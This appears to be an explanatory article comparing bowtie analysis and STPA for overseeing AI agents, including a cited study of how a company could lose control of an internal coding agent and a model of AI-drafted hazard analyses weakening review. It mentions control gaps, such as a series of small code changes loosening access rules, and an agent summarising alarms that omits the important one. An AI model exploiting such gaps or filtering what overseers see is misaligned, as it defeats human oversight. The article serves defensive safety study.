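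### Why few incidents prove little

When accidents are rare, managers who wait to see whether they increase will wait too long. Suppose a harmful change used to reach all customers once every ten years on average, and weaker review now lets one through every two years. The chance of a first year without an accident is still 61%, compared with 90% before. Most companies in this position would have no accident that year and conclude that the change to review had worked.

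A clean record can also make people confident enough to relax another safeguard. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, writes that risk at NASA rose slowly before the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* were lost, while the lack of accidents made people more confident.

The company can learn faster by counting faults that get past one barrier and stop at the next, because these near misses are much more common than accidents. For example, a harmful change that staged release catches has already passed the tests and both reviewers. McLeod and Randle advise organisations to investigate any barrier failure as a potentially serious incident. But a near-miss count can mislead, because it also falls if staged release gets worse at detecting trouble.

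### What bowties handle badly

A bowtie shows the paths an accident could take through a system at one moment. It doesn't show gradual changes, such as a reviewer reading less of what they review over the years. The procedure above partly makes up for this with degradation factors and repeated measurement, but somebody has to keep the diagram up to date.

The assumption that barriers are independent is a deeper problem. Frempong-Kore and colleagues say it is reasonable for a backup power supply and a spare sensor, but much less so for digital barriers that one attacker could reach. They also note that the bowtie maps barriers without showing how much protection each provides. An analyst can add information about both dependence and protection, but people who see only the finished diagram may still feel safe because it shows many barriers.

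McLeod and Randle list eight concerns about how bowties treat people. Analysts often treat human error as a threat, include too many weak barriers and expect more of staff than they can deliver in an emergency. They also rarely consider how decisions higher up in the organisation affect front-line staff. These concerns come from a workshop of about 30 specialists and later discussions, so they reflect professional experience and do not show how common each fault is. Most are faults in how people use the method, which a careful analyst can avoid.

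Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using bowties in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, their study of how an AI company could lose control of a coding agent it uses internally. They objected that bowties trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and need a clear triggering event. A gradual loss of control may have no such event. McLeod and Randle had already rejected a similar criticism, arguing that using a bowtie requires no assumption about how a threat develops and that the diagram only shows what could block it. Both arguments have merit, since an analyst can include a gradual process in a bowtie if they already know about it, but the bowtie gives little help in discovering one.

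### STPA and control loops

The main alternative is *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Leveson developed. It treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst draws who or what controls each process, which commands they can give and what feedback they receive, and then considers four ways in which a command could be unsafe. For the engineer who can halt a staged release, they might look like this:

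| Way a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The engineer lets a harmful release continue |
| Somebody gives it when it causes harm | The engineer halts a release that contains an urgent security fix |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engineer halts the release after it has reached everyone |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The engineer lifts the halt before anyone has found the cause |

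In STPA, the analyst then asks how each unsafe action could happen. For example, an engineer might let a harmful release continue because the AI agent that now summarises the alarms left out the important one. A bowtie analyst would find this problem by asking whether the barrier relies on information from the agent. An STPA analyst would find it more directly, because the feedback to the engineer is already on the diagram.

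The final step in Leveson's version is to analyze how the controls could degrade over time. This step is standard in her method but optional in Primatech's bowtie procedure. In her example, a warning light shows whether a high-energy power supply is off before anyone reaches inside. Operators might work around the light if it slows them down, or someone might move equipment in front of it. The analyst records the assumption that people see and use the light, and later audits check whether they still do.

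Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They found that companies describe the controls that enforce their rules on access, permitted commands and isolation, but not who writes and maintains those rules. Code review covers one change at a time, so a long series of small changes that together loosen the rules could pass. The documents also named someone who could expand an AI system's use early, but nobody with the matching power to restrict it.

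These are gaps in what companies publish, so the missing roles may exist internally. Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that other analysts could draw the system differently and find other hazards.

Few studies compare the methods directly. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues had mining staff try four methods, including STPA but not bowties, in three one-day workshops with eight or nine participants each. Participants rated STPA the hardest to learn and the second most effective. The effectiveness ranking means little, because the average scores ranged only from 3.70 to 3.96 out of 5 and the follow-up survey from one workshop was missing. The more useful conclusion is that no single method was enough.

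Combining bowtie analysis with STPA makes sense for AI oversight. McLeod and Randle say a bowtie can draw on the results of a systems analysis such as Leveson's. The software company could keep the bowtie as an overview that managers and engineers both understand, and use STPA where an AI agent both takes actions and reports on them.

### When AI drafts the analysis

Hazard analysis is slow, and companies increasingly give the first draft to AI. AI can then weaken the analysis itself, which is the kind of problem the analysis is meant to find. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that an AI draft narrows what engineers think of, and models this with four mechanisms. Each mechanism reduces engineers' ability to find hazards the AI missed.

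| Mechanism | What happens | Assumed share of ability that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Engineers look for the kinds of hazard the AI listed | 80% |
| Attention allocation | They spend most of their time checking the AI's entries | 30% |
| Confidence asymmetry | They drop some of their own findings because the AI did not report them | 70% |
| Time compression | Managers shorten the schedule because the draft took minutes | 60% |

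Multiplying these figures leaves about 10%. Siddique then compares four ways of working, assuming that an engineer alone finds 85% of the safety issues and the AI alone finds 65%.

| Way of working | Issues found in the model |
|---|---|
| The AI drafts the analysis and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Engineers do the analysis, and the AI only formats and cross-references it | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
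| An engineer drafts the analysis and the AI then looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique calls the values for the four mechanisms illustrative and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The two detection rates are also assumptions. The percentages in the second table therefore show only what the formulas give for assumed values, and a company cannot use them to estimate how much its own analysis would suffer.

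The formulas are still useful for finding out which assumptions matter. Write h for the share of issues an engineer finds alone, a for the share the AI finds, and s for the share of ability that remains after reading the draft. With one reviewer, the first way of working finds

a + (1 − a) × s × h

With Siddique's detection rates, the combined rate reaches the engineer's own 85% only if s is at least 67%. If s is 10%, the AI would have to find about 84% of the issues alone. The paper states this threshold as 74%, but its formula gives 84%. The lower figure would be correct only if reviewers kept about half their ability. A company that lets AI write the first draft is therefore relying on a very good AI or on unusually independent reviewers.

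Some of the differences between the ways of working come from unequal assumptions. The separate analyses involve three engineers, while the reviewed draft involves only one. Three independent reviewers of the draft would find 73%, narrowing the gap from 20 points to about 15. The 90% for the engineer who drafts first also assumes that managers allow enough time for the draft. If time pressure lowers the engineer's ability to 60%, as the model assumes for a reviewed draft, the result falls to 67% and the advantage of drafting first disappears. Giving the engineer enough time may therefore matter as much as deciding who drafts first.

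The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because people in other jobs behaved similarly in experiments on automation bias. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities. In another study, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands ChatGPT-4 listed in an STPA exercise. Newer models probably do better, but it is hard to say how much because nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards to score them against.

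An outside assessor may not be able to tell from the finished document whether an engineer thought about the hazards independently or merely edited the AI's list. Companies should therefore record who drafted each part and what the reviewer had seen beforehand.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built some of these records into an AI tool for STPA. They first applied STPA to such tools in general and found hazards such as invented safety standards, requirements too vague to test and missing records of how the AI produced a result. Their tool logs every request to the AI model and can compare the answers of several models. It will not produce a report for distribution while its automatic checks find errors, unless an engineer overrides the block and gives a reason.

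The tool also creates four blank entries for each listed command, one for each way the command could be unsafe. The AI has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. This makes the analysis complete only for the commands on the list, and the AI writes that list too. If it leaves out an unofficial check, such as a technician who would notice 38 tablets, the tool will not create entries for it. The people who do the work should therefore write their own list of safeguards before they see the AI's.
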